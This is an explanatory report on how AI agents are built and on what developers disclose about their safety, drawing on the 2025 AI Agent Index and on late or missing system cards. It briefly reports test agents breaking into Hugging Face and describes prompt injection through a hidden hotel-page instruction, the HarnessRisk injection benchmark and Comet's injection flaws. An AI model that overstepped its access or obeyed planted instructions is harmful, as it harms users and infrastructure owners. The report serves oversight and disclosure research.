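# Transparency gaps in the deployment of AI agents, and the disclosure that could close them

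## What is an AI agent, and who needs to know what about it?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out multi-step tasks, using tools and with limited human involvement. A chatbot can describe the flights to Rome, while an agent built on the same model can search the airlines' websites, compare fares, enter the passenger's details and pay. Companies now sell agents that write software, browse the web and do routine office work. They know how their agents work, how they performed in testing and how they have failed, but they publish only some of this information. Researchers, customers, civil society groups and governments have to make decisions about agents using what the companies release and what they can work out for themselves. The transparency gap is the difference between what the companies know and what these groups know.

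There is no single agreed definition of "agent". The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, counts anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, including a thermostat. Recent definitions add planning, tool use and some independence from the user. Independence comes in degrees, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of competing criteria, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

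### Building one from its parts

*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The model turns text or screenshots into text. By itself, it cannot open a web page, remember earlier sessions or spend money. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and instructions. De Macedo reports in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) that Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent makes the same distinction, with Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

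Suppose a company wants an agent that books business trips with a saved payment card. The harness passes the traveller's request to the model, the model responds with an action ("search flights to Rome, 3 May"), and the harness carries out the action and returns the result. This loop repeats until the booking is complete. De Macedo points out that without the loop, the system answers once and stops. The agent also needs tools to search fares, browse the web and charge the card. Its memory holds passport details and seat preferences, and it needs a rule for choosing which of forty search results to return to the model. Standing instructions tell the model to prefer refundable fares. Permissions determine which actions go ahead automatically (searching) and which need a person's approval (paying). A sandbox, an enforced boundary around what the agent's software can reach, limits it to a list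 of travel sites. The harness also checks and logs the work and handles retries and timeouts, which matter because retrying after a payment page freezes could buy a second ticket.

In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) divide the agent harness into eight components. Their evidence comes from coding agents, and they call the scheme's fit to other kinds of agent a hypothesis. They insist on separating the sandbox from permissions, a distinction that is useful when something goes wrong. If an agent stays within its approved travel sites but buys the wrong ticket, the sandbox worked and the permissions failed. An approval rule, in turn, doesn't help once the agent has got outside its sandbox.

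They also separate instructions from enforced rules. A sales brochure could say that an agent "always asks before paying" whether the model has only been instructed to ask, and may not comply, or the payment system blocks the charge until the traveller clicks to approve it.

The deployer, the business or person who puts an agent to work on real tasks, adds the last layer. Here that is the traveller's employer, which might cap fares at $800, shorten the list of airlines and switch off approval for tickets under $200. A developer is a company that builds a model or an agent. The model developer, which trains the model, can be a separate firm from the agent developer, which pays to use the model and writes the harness. So three organisations may each have part of the information needed to predict what the agent will do with the card, and they don't necessarily see what the others have. Staufer,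 Feng and colleagues found in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) that on platforms where businesses assemble their own agents, neither the platform nor the business can fully see what the other contributed.

### One model, harmless and risky

Suppose two versions of the booking agent use the same model. The first can read travel pages and return a link, and the traveller pays. The second holds the card details and pays without asking. A hotel's page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to reserve the penthouse for ten nights, non-refundable. This is prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material an agent reads, which the agent then follows as if its user had given them. If the model follows the instruction in both versions, the first agent returns an odd recommendation, while the second spends the traveller's money on a booking that can't be refunded.

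Ixigo, an Indian online travel agency, made this choice when it restricted its assistant Tara to a few sources. Its co-founder Rajnish Kumar explains in The Business Times' *Last to board* that an AI with more tools becomes less predictable. Because of the restriction, Tara could not look up the dates of a conference in Mumbai when a reporter asked for a trip there, and it offered flights a week early.

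In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by running the same models in three harnesses through 128 simulated tasks. Each task had a malicious instruction planted in a message, web page or file that the agent would encounter. For one model, the planted instruction succeeded about one time in eight in the safest harness and more than half the time in the riskiest. No single harness was safest for every model. The services were mock-ups and a second AI model did the scoring, so the differences between harnesses probably deserve more weight than the exact rates.

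This dependence on the harness may grow as models get stronger. *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, reports that stronger models vary more between harnesses, and that the same task can end in harm under one harness but not another. Capability also varies by harness. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 app-development tasks on which one model scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, though that comparison did not equalise computing power.

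In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and datasets. Afterwards, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure in such tests. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI states that this tendency "can drop over 100x" with the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions) of its public ChatGPT product. Gertler and colleagues caution that this is the developer's own figure, holds for one evaluation and is not a general safety multiplier. If a product's harness makes that much difference, a good result for the product is also weak evidence about the same model in a research cluster or in another company's harness.

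A system card is a developer's published report on the testing, risks and safeguards of a model or product. If it covers only the model, it describes just one component of the agent. An employer who wants to know what the booking agent does with a payment card needs an agent-specific system card, which reports tests of the whole agent, including its harness.

### How much is left to the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user. They rank agents by the role that remains for the user. Applied to travel, their five levels look roughly like this:

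- L1, operator: the user directs and the agent helps when called on. The traveller plans the trip and asks for a comparison of two fares. Microsoft Copilot is one of their examples.
- L2, collaborator: user and agent plan and work together, and the user can take over at any point. The traveller picks the flights while the agent looks for hotels.
- L3, consultant: the agent leads and asks for preferences. It drafts the whole trip, then asks whether a long layover is worth the saving.
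- L4, approver: the agent contacts the user only when it gets stuck or needs a sign-off. It assembles everything and asks once, before charging the card.
- L5, observer: the user can watch the logs and press an emergency off switch, and that is all. The agent books and pays. Their examples are research systems, among them The AI Scientist, which automates research.

Feng and colleagues sketch how one model with one set of tools would handle the same request at each of the five levels. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, and that a very capable agent can still stop and ask. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, adopts the levels.

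An agent's autonomy level doesn't measure how much damage it could do. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator is highly autonomous and nearly harmless. Approval can also become a reflex, which Feng and colleagues worry about at L4. They add that an agent that can earn money after one click of approval carries much the same risk as one that needs no click. An employer who sees that the booking agent is rated L4 learns when it will ask for approval, but not whether tired staff will read the request before approving it.

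### Disclosure, documentation, access and verification

People who call for transparency may want different things. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) argues that the word has too many meanings to state a policy goal. Four narrower terms help separate these meanings. Documentation is the written record, such as test results, a list of permissions or a log, which a company may never share. Disclosure means giving information to outsiders. Access means letting outsiders examine a system or its records, or question its developer's staff. Verification means an outsider checks that a developer's claim is true. This often requires access, but a researcher can also buy the booking agent and see whether it asks before paying.

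A proposal by Feng and colleagues for "autonomy certificates" includes all four. The developer writes a case, with evidence, that its agent stays at or below a given level of autonomy (documentation). It gives the case to an independent body (disclosure), along with a copy of the agent that runs privately (access). The body tests for itself whether the agent behaves as the developer claims (verification). If it does, the body issues a certificate that other developers and other agents can read. A new tool or operating environment can void the certificate, and the developer then has to apply again.

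That sequence includes disclosure to a named body and ends with disclosure to everyone. Companies have reasons to leave things out of what they publish, because rivals and attackers read it. A confidential filing with a regulator can go into more detail, but the traveller and the airline never see it, and outside researchers can't tell whether the regulator asked the right questions. Gertler and colleagues suggest a compromise for harnesses, which is to publish a description without source code or private prompts and keep the underlying files so that an authorised checker can compare the two.

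After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI wrote its own technical report. It also announced that METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety organisations, would assess how the models had behaved (OpenAI, 2026). A reader who doubts the company's account can compare it with the outside assessment.

### Six outsiders and one booking agent

The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* describes a real purchase of this kind. The customer approved a specific flight and amount, and the system would have blocked any payment that didn't match. The agent never saw the card number, and the airline remained the merchant. A traveller could not have worked out most of this from the chat window, and different people need to know different parts of it.

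| Outsider | What they must know | For which decision |
|---|---|---|
| The user | When the agent asks before paying, whether it can see the card number, how to stop it, who refunds a wrong booking | Whether to hand over the card, and with what limit |
| The employer who deploys it | Which settings the employer controls, which the developer can change, whether anyone tested the agent with these tools, where staff data goes | Whether to buy it, and what permissions and spending cap to set |
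| The airline's website | Whether the visitor is an agent, whose it is, and what its user has authorised | Whether to admit it, limit it or refuse the booking |
| A researcher | The exact model, harness and settings behind a test result, and what changed during the run | Whether the result is repeatable and applies to the product on sale |
| A consumer group | How often bookings go wrong, what the errors cost, who bears the loss | Whether to warn the public or press for a rule |
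| A regulator | Which company controls which part, what serious failures have occurred, whether a human made the declarations that the law requires | Whether to investigate, order a fix or change the rules |

A user can learn some of this by trying an agent. In Afar's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*, a journalist asked Google's Gemini agent for a flight to Cancún and waited 21 minutes for a $767 fare. Google's conversational search found one $138 cheaper in under ten seconds. The agent did ask before buying. But one trial is little evidence of how often things go wrong, which is what a consumer group needs to know. Anecdotes circulate instead. Engadget's *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026), for example, repeats a law firm's account of an AI concierge that booked a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida, for a traveller flying to Naples, Italy.

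On 11 November 2026 United Airlines barred outside agents from its booking systems unless they have its written permission, according to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*. The ban applies even when the traveller supervises the agent, and United says it will cancel bookings made by unauthorised agents without notice. The airline cited shared passwords, unintended purchases and federal rules, since passengers at check-in must themselves acknowledge that their bags contain nothing prohibited. Its chief executive, Scott Kirby, also said he did not want to create "another middleman", so safety is probably not the only motive. Delta and American have made some allowance for AI-assisted transactions. A month before United's move, JPMorgan Chase had barred outside agents from customer accounts, as PYMNTS's *United Blocks AI Agents as Airbnb and OpenAI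 Build Their Own* reports. To apply policies like these, a company must know when an agent is on its site. Travellers also need to know whether the airline will honour a ticket the agent buys.

### Starting from the reader

In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (September 2026) argue that companies should publish reports to help readers make informed decisions, and should therefore first decide who those readers are. Investors allocate capital, governments write and enforce rules, civil society groups defend people's rights, and researchers work on safety, so no single report will serve them all. They borrow a test from financial reporting, under which information is material if omitting or misstating it could reasonably be expected to influence the main readers' decisions. A benchmark score may be material to a researcher or a customer but not to an investor.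 They also want the reports to be regular, accurate and comparable between companies.

Both men have an interest in the article's argument. The article discloses that Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, whose draft disclosure recommendations it promotes, and that Allison-Hope, an independent consultant, has the Partnership as a client. But others make similar points. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that current policies on AI data take too little account of research on what makes disclosure effective. The CLeAR Documentation Framework, a 2024 report that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center announced, asks that documents be clear and useful to their intended audience.

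The principle fits the booking agent reasonably well. A long system card on a model's hacking skills doesn't help a traveller who wants to know about refunds. It is harder to settle who should draw up the list of readers. A company choosing alone would likely begin with customers and investors, and Allison-Hope and Wallace say that much of their own work concerns investors. The company could easily leave out the airline, which may have no contract with the agent's developer but still has to decide how to respond to the agent. Researchers pose a different problem, because part of their job is to find failures that nobody thought to report.

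Several rows of the table also depend on the same few facts: which model is used, in which harness, with which permissions, and whether anyone tested that combination. Gertler and colleagues propose recording these facts once and issuing them in two forms, one that buyers and auditors can read and one for machines that run benchmarks. The presentation would then depend on the audience, but a company would have less room to decide that some readers don't need the facts.

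## What do companies publish about their agents, and what do they leave out?

Companies publish plenty about their agents' capabilities and prices, but much less about their safety. The main evidence comes from the 2025 AI Agent Index, a public database in which Staufer and colleagues recorded what they could find about 30 agents. They released it in February 2026 and revised it in May. They tried to fill in the same 45 fields for every agent, from its price to its safety test results, so readers can count how many are blank.

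### How the researchers chose and described the agents

Staufer and colleagues used AI research tools to draw up a list of 95 candidates, checked it against other lists of agents, and applied three sets of criteria:

- Agency, where an agent had to meet every test. It needed at least L2 autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale, the ability to make three or more tool calls by itself, permission to change things on a computer, and enough versatility to handle loosely worded requests.
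- Impact, where one test was enough. Either the public searched for the agent at least 10,000 times (or gave it 20,000 stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code), or its developer was worth at least $1 billion, or the developer belonged to certain industry bodies or had signed certain safety commitments.
- Practicality, where again every test applied. The public had to be able to get the agent, use it without engineering skills and put it to general work.

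The last test excludes many products. An agent that only books travel or only reviews contracts would fail it. Although Anthropic advertises Claude Code for programming, it passes because people can use it for general tasks through code. The final 30 are 12 chat agents, which people direct through conversation; 5 browser agents, which click and type on web pages or devices; and 13 enterprise agents, which businesses configure to do office work.

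The researchers relied on public material, such as documentation, websites, demo videos and terms of service. They opened accounts and tried the interfaces where they could, but did not test how the agents behave. Seven of the nine authors filled in the fields, each covering particular categories for all 30 agents, and a second person reviewed every entry.

On 12 December 2025 the researchers sent the companies their draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January, a four-week period that included Christmas and New Year. By the time of publication 23% had replied in some form, and only 4 of 30 had made substantive comments. Not replying doesn't mean a company agreed that its entries were right, but few companies used the chance to point to documents the researchers had missed.

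### More than half of the safety fields are blank

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. They cover guardrails (measures that block harmful actions), sandboxing, the kinds of risk the developer evaluated, the results of its internal tests, third-party testing, benchmark scores, programmes for reporting security flaws, and known incidents. Across 30 agents, that makes 240 entries, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them, or 56%.

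Enterprise agents had the highest share of empty safety fields, at 66%, followed by browser agents at 60% and chat agents at 44%. A business that buys an enterprise agent gives it access to customer records and may let it start work unsupervised whenever an email arrives, yet has the least published safety information about it.

The information that matters most for judging risk is among the least disclosed. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Nine agents had no documented guardrails. Only nine had documented sandboxing or similar isolation, and most of these were programmers' tools and browser agents. Eighteen had a programme for outsiders to report security flaws. High autonomy didn't reliably bring more disclosure. According to the University of Cambridge's press release of 20 February 2026, *Most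 AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, 13 agents had "frontier levels" of autonomy, and the developers of only four of them had published any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

Companies document other aspects of their agents much better than safety. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of all 1,350 fields. Excluding the safety fields, 92 of 1,110 were blank, or about 8%, compared with 56% of the safety fields.

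That subtraction only works if both counts treat blanks the same way, and they seem to. The researchers wrote "None found" where they found no public information and "None" where they had confirmed that something was absent. The total appears to treat "None found" as a blank, and the safety count evidently does too. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry has something in every safety field except known incidents, which reads "None found", and Staufer and colleagues write that Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight. If "None found" had counted as information, ChatGPT Agent would have had all eight as well.

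This rule oddly leaves a field blank when an agent has no known incidents and fills it when an agent's flaws have made the news. Eight of the 30 agents had known incidents or reported security concerns, so at most 22 of the 135 blanks arose this way. The safety category also includes benchmark scores, which mostly measure capability and are reported for nine agents. If we exclude both fields for every agent, at least 51% of the remaining safety fields are blank.

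The 8% for the other fields also needs adjusting, because it understates how much companies leave out. Those 1,110 fields include each agent's name, website and developer, as well as figures the researchers gathered themselves, such as search volume. No company could have left these blank. A stricter comparison would use only the 17 fields for each agent that cover technology, user control and dealings with websites and other agents. Even if all 92 blanks were in those fields, which they aren't, 18% would be empty. The fairest comparison therefore lies somewhere between 56% against 8% and 51% against 18%, which is still a wide gap.

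Outside safety, the fields most often left blank are those on how agents interact with others, including whether they identify themselves as AI. Completed fields can also contain little detail. Entries average 14 words, and the one for the model inside Perplexity's Comet browser reads "unsure".

News coverage from February used slightly different numbers. The Cambridge release reported 198 blanks in total, with 64% of safety fields blank for browser agents, 63% for enterprise agents and 43% for chat agents. The May revision reversed the order of browser and enterprise agents. The Index includes only five browser agents, so a single field changes their score by 2.5 percentage points, and the order of those two categories probably doesn't mean much. Chat agents clearly have the smallest share of blanks in both versions.

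### Two agent-specific system cards, or four

Staufer and colleagues name four products with agent-specific system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In one of their case studies, they name only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, and they don't explain why the two lists differ.

The sample entry for Claude Code suggests a reason. Four of its eight safety fields refer to the system card for the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.5, which has a section on misuse of agents and reports an outside benchmark of attacks on a model using tools. These tests of agent-like behaviour are more informative to a customer than tests of conversation would be, but the entry doesn't establish that Anthropic ran them in Claude Code's own harness, with the permissions and sandbox that customers get. Claude Code is therefore a doubtful case, even though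 it's the best-documented agent in the Index.

The count of third-party tests is also slightly inconsistent. The paper reports no information on such testing for 23 agents, which should leave seven with some, but it lists documented testing for only three (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex). ChatGPT Agent is not on that list, although its entry records that SecureBio tested it for biological risks. Even on the most generous reading of these discrepancies, only four products have a system card of their own, and most of the others have published no safety results.

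Disclosure also depends on the kind of product as well as the company. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent has a detailed card, but for AgentKit, OpenAI's kit for businesses that want to build agents, Staufer and colleagues found optional guardrails and little information about built-in protections. They found much the same for Zapier and Salesforce. This is partly understandable, because a platform can't test agents its customers haven't built yet. But it could test its own templates and default settings, and the researchers tried to assess the most capable agent a customer could readily set up on each platform.

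### Stopping an agent and seeing what it did

Companies do better at documenting the controls that users operate directly. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and the office automation tool n8n had no documented stop control, even though they carry out tasks autonomously. In the AI Agent Index's *Mobile Agent* entry, the researchers note that there doesn't seem to be an on-screen way to stop the agent once it is running. They may have missed a stop command, but users could have the same difficulty finding it.

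Some business platforms only let a customer stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. If a company's invoicing agent starts sending wrong bills, the company may also have to switch off the agent that answers customers in order to stop it.

Comet's users can pause or stop it at any time, according to its entry in the Index, but they have little chance to redirect it while it works. Staufer and colleagues found five agents in the Index that users can't easily steer during a task. Among the others, three command-line agents, which take typed instructions and work directly on a computer's files, ask for approval before sensitive steps such as editing a file or running a command. Four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Five agents offer a "watch mode", which lets a person follow critical actions as they happen.

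To check what an agent did, a user needs an action trace, a record of the steps the agent took. Ten agents provide a detailed trace along with the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. Another six show a summary of the reasoning without a detailed record of the tools used. A traveller trying to find out why an agent bought the wrong ticket would want to know which page it read and which button it pressed, and a summary might leave that out. For many enterprise agents, the public documents don't make clear whether customers can monitor individual runs. Twelve of the 30 agents offer no usage monitoring, or only notify users when they hit a limit.

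All of these counts describe controls that are documented or visible in the interface. The researchers ran no experiments, so they can't say how quickly an agent stops, what it leaves half-finished, or whether the trace is complete. Hardly any developers have published such results either.

### Three agents compared

Staufer and colleagues examined one popular agent of each type in more detail, describing each as it stood on 31 December 2025, the Index's cutoff date.

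| | ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | Comet (Perplexity) | Breeze Agents (HubSpot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Chat | Browser | Enterprise |
| Autonomy | L2 to L4 | L4 to L5 | L1 to L3 during set-up, L5 when an event triggers it |
| Approval | Needed for sensitive steps such as checkout | Researchers saw no requests for approval | Needed by default, but agents triggered automatically can run without it |
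| Stop control | At any time | At any time | None documented |
| Containment | Runs on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts | None documented | Works mostly on internal databases and company tools |
| Internal safety results | Published in a system card | None found | None found |
| Outside safety testing | SecureBio, on biological risks | None found | PacketLabs, on security, with no results published |

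OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent for misuse, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), false statements, bias, prompt injection, hacking skill, biological and other weapons risks, and autonomy. It also explained that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Publishing this reasoning is useful because it lets outsiders dispute it.

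For the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI measured resistance to prompt injection with its own internal datasets, so outsiders can't repeat the test that is probably most relevant to someone giving the agent a payment card. The system card may also be out of date. In late August 2026, it still bore its original date of 17 July 2025, and it describes a model in the same family as o3. The Index entry for the end of 2025 lists newer models, including GPT-5.1. That list might describe the ChatGPT menu in general, but if the agent moved to a newer model, the system card reports tests of an earlier version.

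Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, has four blank safety fields out of eight in the AI Agent Index, slightly fewer than the average of 4.5. But one of its four filled fields lists only problems that other people raised. Brave, which makes a rival browser, found that Comet was open to prompt injection from web pages. Comet also drew scrutiny for a hidden interface that could run commands on the user's computer, outside the browser. Perplexity has published research on defending browser agents against prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no test results for Comet itself. They count it among the agents with the highest autonomy and describe its safety disclosure as minimal.

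Opera's Neon browser has the same number of blanks but is a rather different product. The AI Agent Index's *Opera Neon* entry rates it L3 because it asks the user to approve a plan before it starts. It also pauses before completing transactions and keeps its agent away from high-risk pages such as banking sites. Opera published no internal safety results either. Someone choosing between the two browsers would learn more from these descriptions than from the number of blanks.

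HubSpot sells software for sales, marketing and customer service. Its customers create Breeze agents by filling in templates, and the agents run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot documents its compliance with standards such as SOC 2, which concerns how a company protects customer data, and HIPAA, the American law on health records. It also had PacketLabs try to break into Breeze, but didn't publish the method or the results. Adversa AI claims in *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks* that the test confirmed that prompt injection was not fully fixed. This would matter to customers if true, but Adversa is a security vendor and its claim needs checking against the test report.

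HubSpot has since published a more detailed page, *Breeze Agents*, on its trust site. A version from April 2026 lists 14 agents, each with a data-flow diagram and the names of the same three security or risk frameworks. One framework comes from NIST, the American standards institute, and two come from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses. The page lists the same frameworks for the agent that resolves customers' support tickets as for the one that turns call transcripts into notes, though a mistake by the first could reach a customer before any employee sees it. The diagrams may help a buyer's security team, but the page doesn't report what HubSpot tested under each framework or how the agents performed.

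### Is this safety-washing?

Staufer and colleagues suggest that this pattern is a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish high-level statements about safety and ethics but selectively disclose the evidence needed to judge the risk. In the Cambridge release, Staufer said that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying model.

Companies refer to an AI safety framework for half of the agents. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages severe risks from its models. Only five agents had no documented security or compliance standard, but researchers found internal safety results for just five. A buyer comparing products would see many certificates and policies and very few measurements. The certificates are worth having, but a company can protect its customers' data properly and still sell an agent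 that follows instructions hidden in a web page.

Staufer's statement that developers are much more forthcoming about what their agents can do is true of feature lists and advertised uses, but less so of test results. Nine agents have capability benchmarks and five have internal safety results, while most of the companies publish no measurements of either kind. The charge of safety-washing is also a poor fit for companies that make no large claims about safety, and ten of the 30 agents had no documented safety framework.

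"None found" in the Index could mean that a company never tested its agent, that it tested the agent and kept the results private, or that it relied on tests by the firm that supplied the model. HubSpot clearly commissioned a test. Other companies may show reports to large customers under a confidentiality agreement, and the Index would not pick those up. Outside China and the big AI developers, most companies' agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so these companies can easily rely on the supplier's tests, even though those tests don't cover the harness.

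These possibilities call for different responses. Requiring companies to publish existing test results would help only where tests exist, though it might embarrass a company that hasn't tested its agent. Staufer and colleagues can't tell from public documents how many of the 25 agents without published internal results have been tested, and neither can a customer.

The Index may also treat some companies unfairly. Of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, only Z.ai's came with a published safety framework or documented compliance with standards. Language is unlikely to explain all of this, because Staufer and colleagues searched in Mandarin as well as English, and two native Mandarin speakers reviewed the coverage. But they caution that the companies may comply with standards without saying so publicly. They didn't search in any other languages, so they could have missed material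 from firms such as SAP in Germany.

The choice of agents probably pushes the results the other way. The Index favours large companies and well-known products, and an agent could qualify through its developer's safety commitments. Such companies have reputations to protect and staff to write system cards. Smaller developers may well publish less, although some make their code public. Staufer and colleagues say only that the patterns could differ. They also left out agents built for a single field, such as law, and those that companies use only internally.

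### Whether disclosure is improving

The first edition of the AI Agent Index described 67 agents as they stood at the end of 2024. On its *Further Details* page, Casper and colleagues, who compiled the Index, similarly reported limited information about developers' safety policies, internal testing and external testing.

The two editions can't show whether companies became more open during 2025. The second covers fewer than half as many agents, selected by different rules. Staufer and colleagues kept only nine fields unchanged, made 16 by modifying or recombining others, and added 16 new ones. The first edition also included agents from university research groups, which answered the researchers' letters more often than companies did. To measure a trend, someone would have to fill in the same fields again for the same 30 agents, or for those still on sale.

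## Why does publication lag behind release?

Some of the blanks in the AI Agent Index may be delays, because companies sometimes publish a safety report weeks after releasing the product. A few weeks is a long time in this market, where the leading model changes often. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks which model leads its capability index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 leaders through June 2026. Those 17 models stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks, and none stayed there for 100 days.

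Epoch's method makes the turnover look somewhat faster than it is, because it counts any increase in score as a change of leader, even when the difference between the two models isn't statistically significant. Epoch expects that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only significant changes.

This pace is a problem for anyone who surveys agents carefully. Staufer and colleagues described agents as they stood on 31 December 2025 and released their revision on 6 May 2026. By the scores and dates in Epoch's table, six models set records in between, on three days: Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. Google also released a stronger Gemini model in February, so by May all three companies whose models run inside most of the indexed agents had released newer models. The Index's entries on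 stop controls and sandboxes may still be accurate, since these don't depend on the model, but a test result it lists may be for a model that customers no longer use.

Academic research is slower still. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) covers 40 research records, nearly all of them journal articles or preprints (papers posted before peer review). The newest model named in each record was a median of 281 days old when the record appeared. For preprints alone, the median was 56 days, which is still longer than a typical lead. The records were hand-picked, so these figures don't describe the whole field. Still, a customer deciding in the first month whether to adopt a new agent will probably have to rely on what its developer publishes at launch.

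### Late cards and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, a short report on a model's testing and limits. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google still hadn't published it. Google eventually published the documents, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes them as significantly delayed, and British lawmakers questioned Google about its public commitments to release them.

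The delay may have been partly due to policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) quotes a rule, apparently Google's, of publishing one detailed technical report per model family, with the next due after the 2.5 series became generally available. Under such a rule, people can use an early version well before the detailed report is due.

In 2025, OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, and published its system card weeks later, according to Fortune.

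xAI took longer. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, by Epoch's date, and Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported eight days later that there was no system card. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, six weeks after the release. It was the company's first model card, according to ailabwatch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.

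While the card was missing, people argued about whether xAI had tested the model. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes a researcher, Marks, who criticised Google and OpenAI but said that they had at least tested their models and documented the findings, which xAI had not. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was false to say the company had done no tests for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders could not settle the dispute, because until a developer publishes its report, they cannot tell whether it skipped the tests or is only late in reporting them.

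OpenAI published a system card alongside GPT-5.4 in March 2026, but the card doesn't cover GPT-5.4 Pro, a more expensive version that OpenAI released the same day. Two outside researchers had already discovered the same gap for GPT-5.2 Pro. Mahajan and a co-author (2026) recount in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* that they meant to run a biology benchmark on the standard GPT-5.2 but ran it on the Pro version by mistake, which cost $6,000. The scores were higher than they expected, and they found no safety results from OpenAI to check them against.

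They later added a correction saying that the Pro versions are probably the same model with extra software that makes several attempts at a problem and combines or selects among them, and that OpenAI had left Pro versions without their own cards since at least o3-pro. A commenter on their post thinks that OpenAI regards any such addition as safe if the underlying model is safe. But for GPT-5, OpenAI also ran biological tests on the Pro version, because the additional computing could raise performance. Bai and colleagues found that the same model was much easier to hijack in some harnesses than in others, which is another reason to test the system that customers buy.

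xAI published a card dated 7 April 2026 for its next generation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use and loss of control, as well as biological, chemical and hacking risks. Then in July the company, by now called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 with no card and no safety benchmarks, according to the trade site Forkast. So publishing a card once doesn't seem to have created a habit.

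The largest count comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026 (The Indian Express, *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*). It found published safety results for 31 of the models, but only nine had results out by launch day, so about seven in ten came late. The firm gave no matching figures for American companies, which makes it hard to say whether China is unusual or whether delays have become more common. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control.

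### Trade secrets explain some omissions

Companies have an obvious reason to keep training data private, since a rival who knew what a model had learnt from could gather the same material. Stanford HAI lists training data among four topics on which the whole industry is opaque. IBM is an exception, as the only one of the 13 companies in the study that both gives outside researchers enough detail to reproduce its training data and lets auditors and others examine the data directly. IBM may have less to lose than a company near the top of Epoch's index, but it has shown that a large company can disclose this much.

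The researchers conclude that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) similarly reports that the safety terms in a model's documentation are more closely associated with who developed it than with its popularity or technical features. Neither finding rules out incentives, though. Companies sell to different customers, operate under different laws and have different amounts to lose from bad publicity, so what looks like company choice may partly reflect these differences.

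Several of the indexed agents have no documented stop control. Secrecy is a poor explanation for this omission, because a rival could open a trial account and see whether the product has a stop button. It is a similarly poor explanation when a company doesn't disclose whether an outside firm tested its agent or whether the agent runs in a sandbox. A company might reasonably withhold the text of an attack that still works, but it is harder to see what a rival would gain from knowing how many attacks the company tried.

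Some companies also withhold documents about models they give away. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba have all released models for anyone to download, and Stanford HAI describes all three companies as quite opaque. They could still be protecting their data and training methods, but withholding safety test results protects very little, because a rival can download the model and run its own tests.

### Time and money for testing

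A race for the lead also puts pressure on testing. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected what companies and testers have published about how long outsiders had to examine new models. The compiler used an AI model for the research, spot-checked it and advises readers to consult the originals, so the list is a starting point. It includes:

- three weeks for METR on GPT-5, within the four weeks between its first access and the release
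- eight days for SecureBio on GPT-5.5
- three working days for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, on Claude Opus 4.6.

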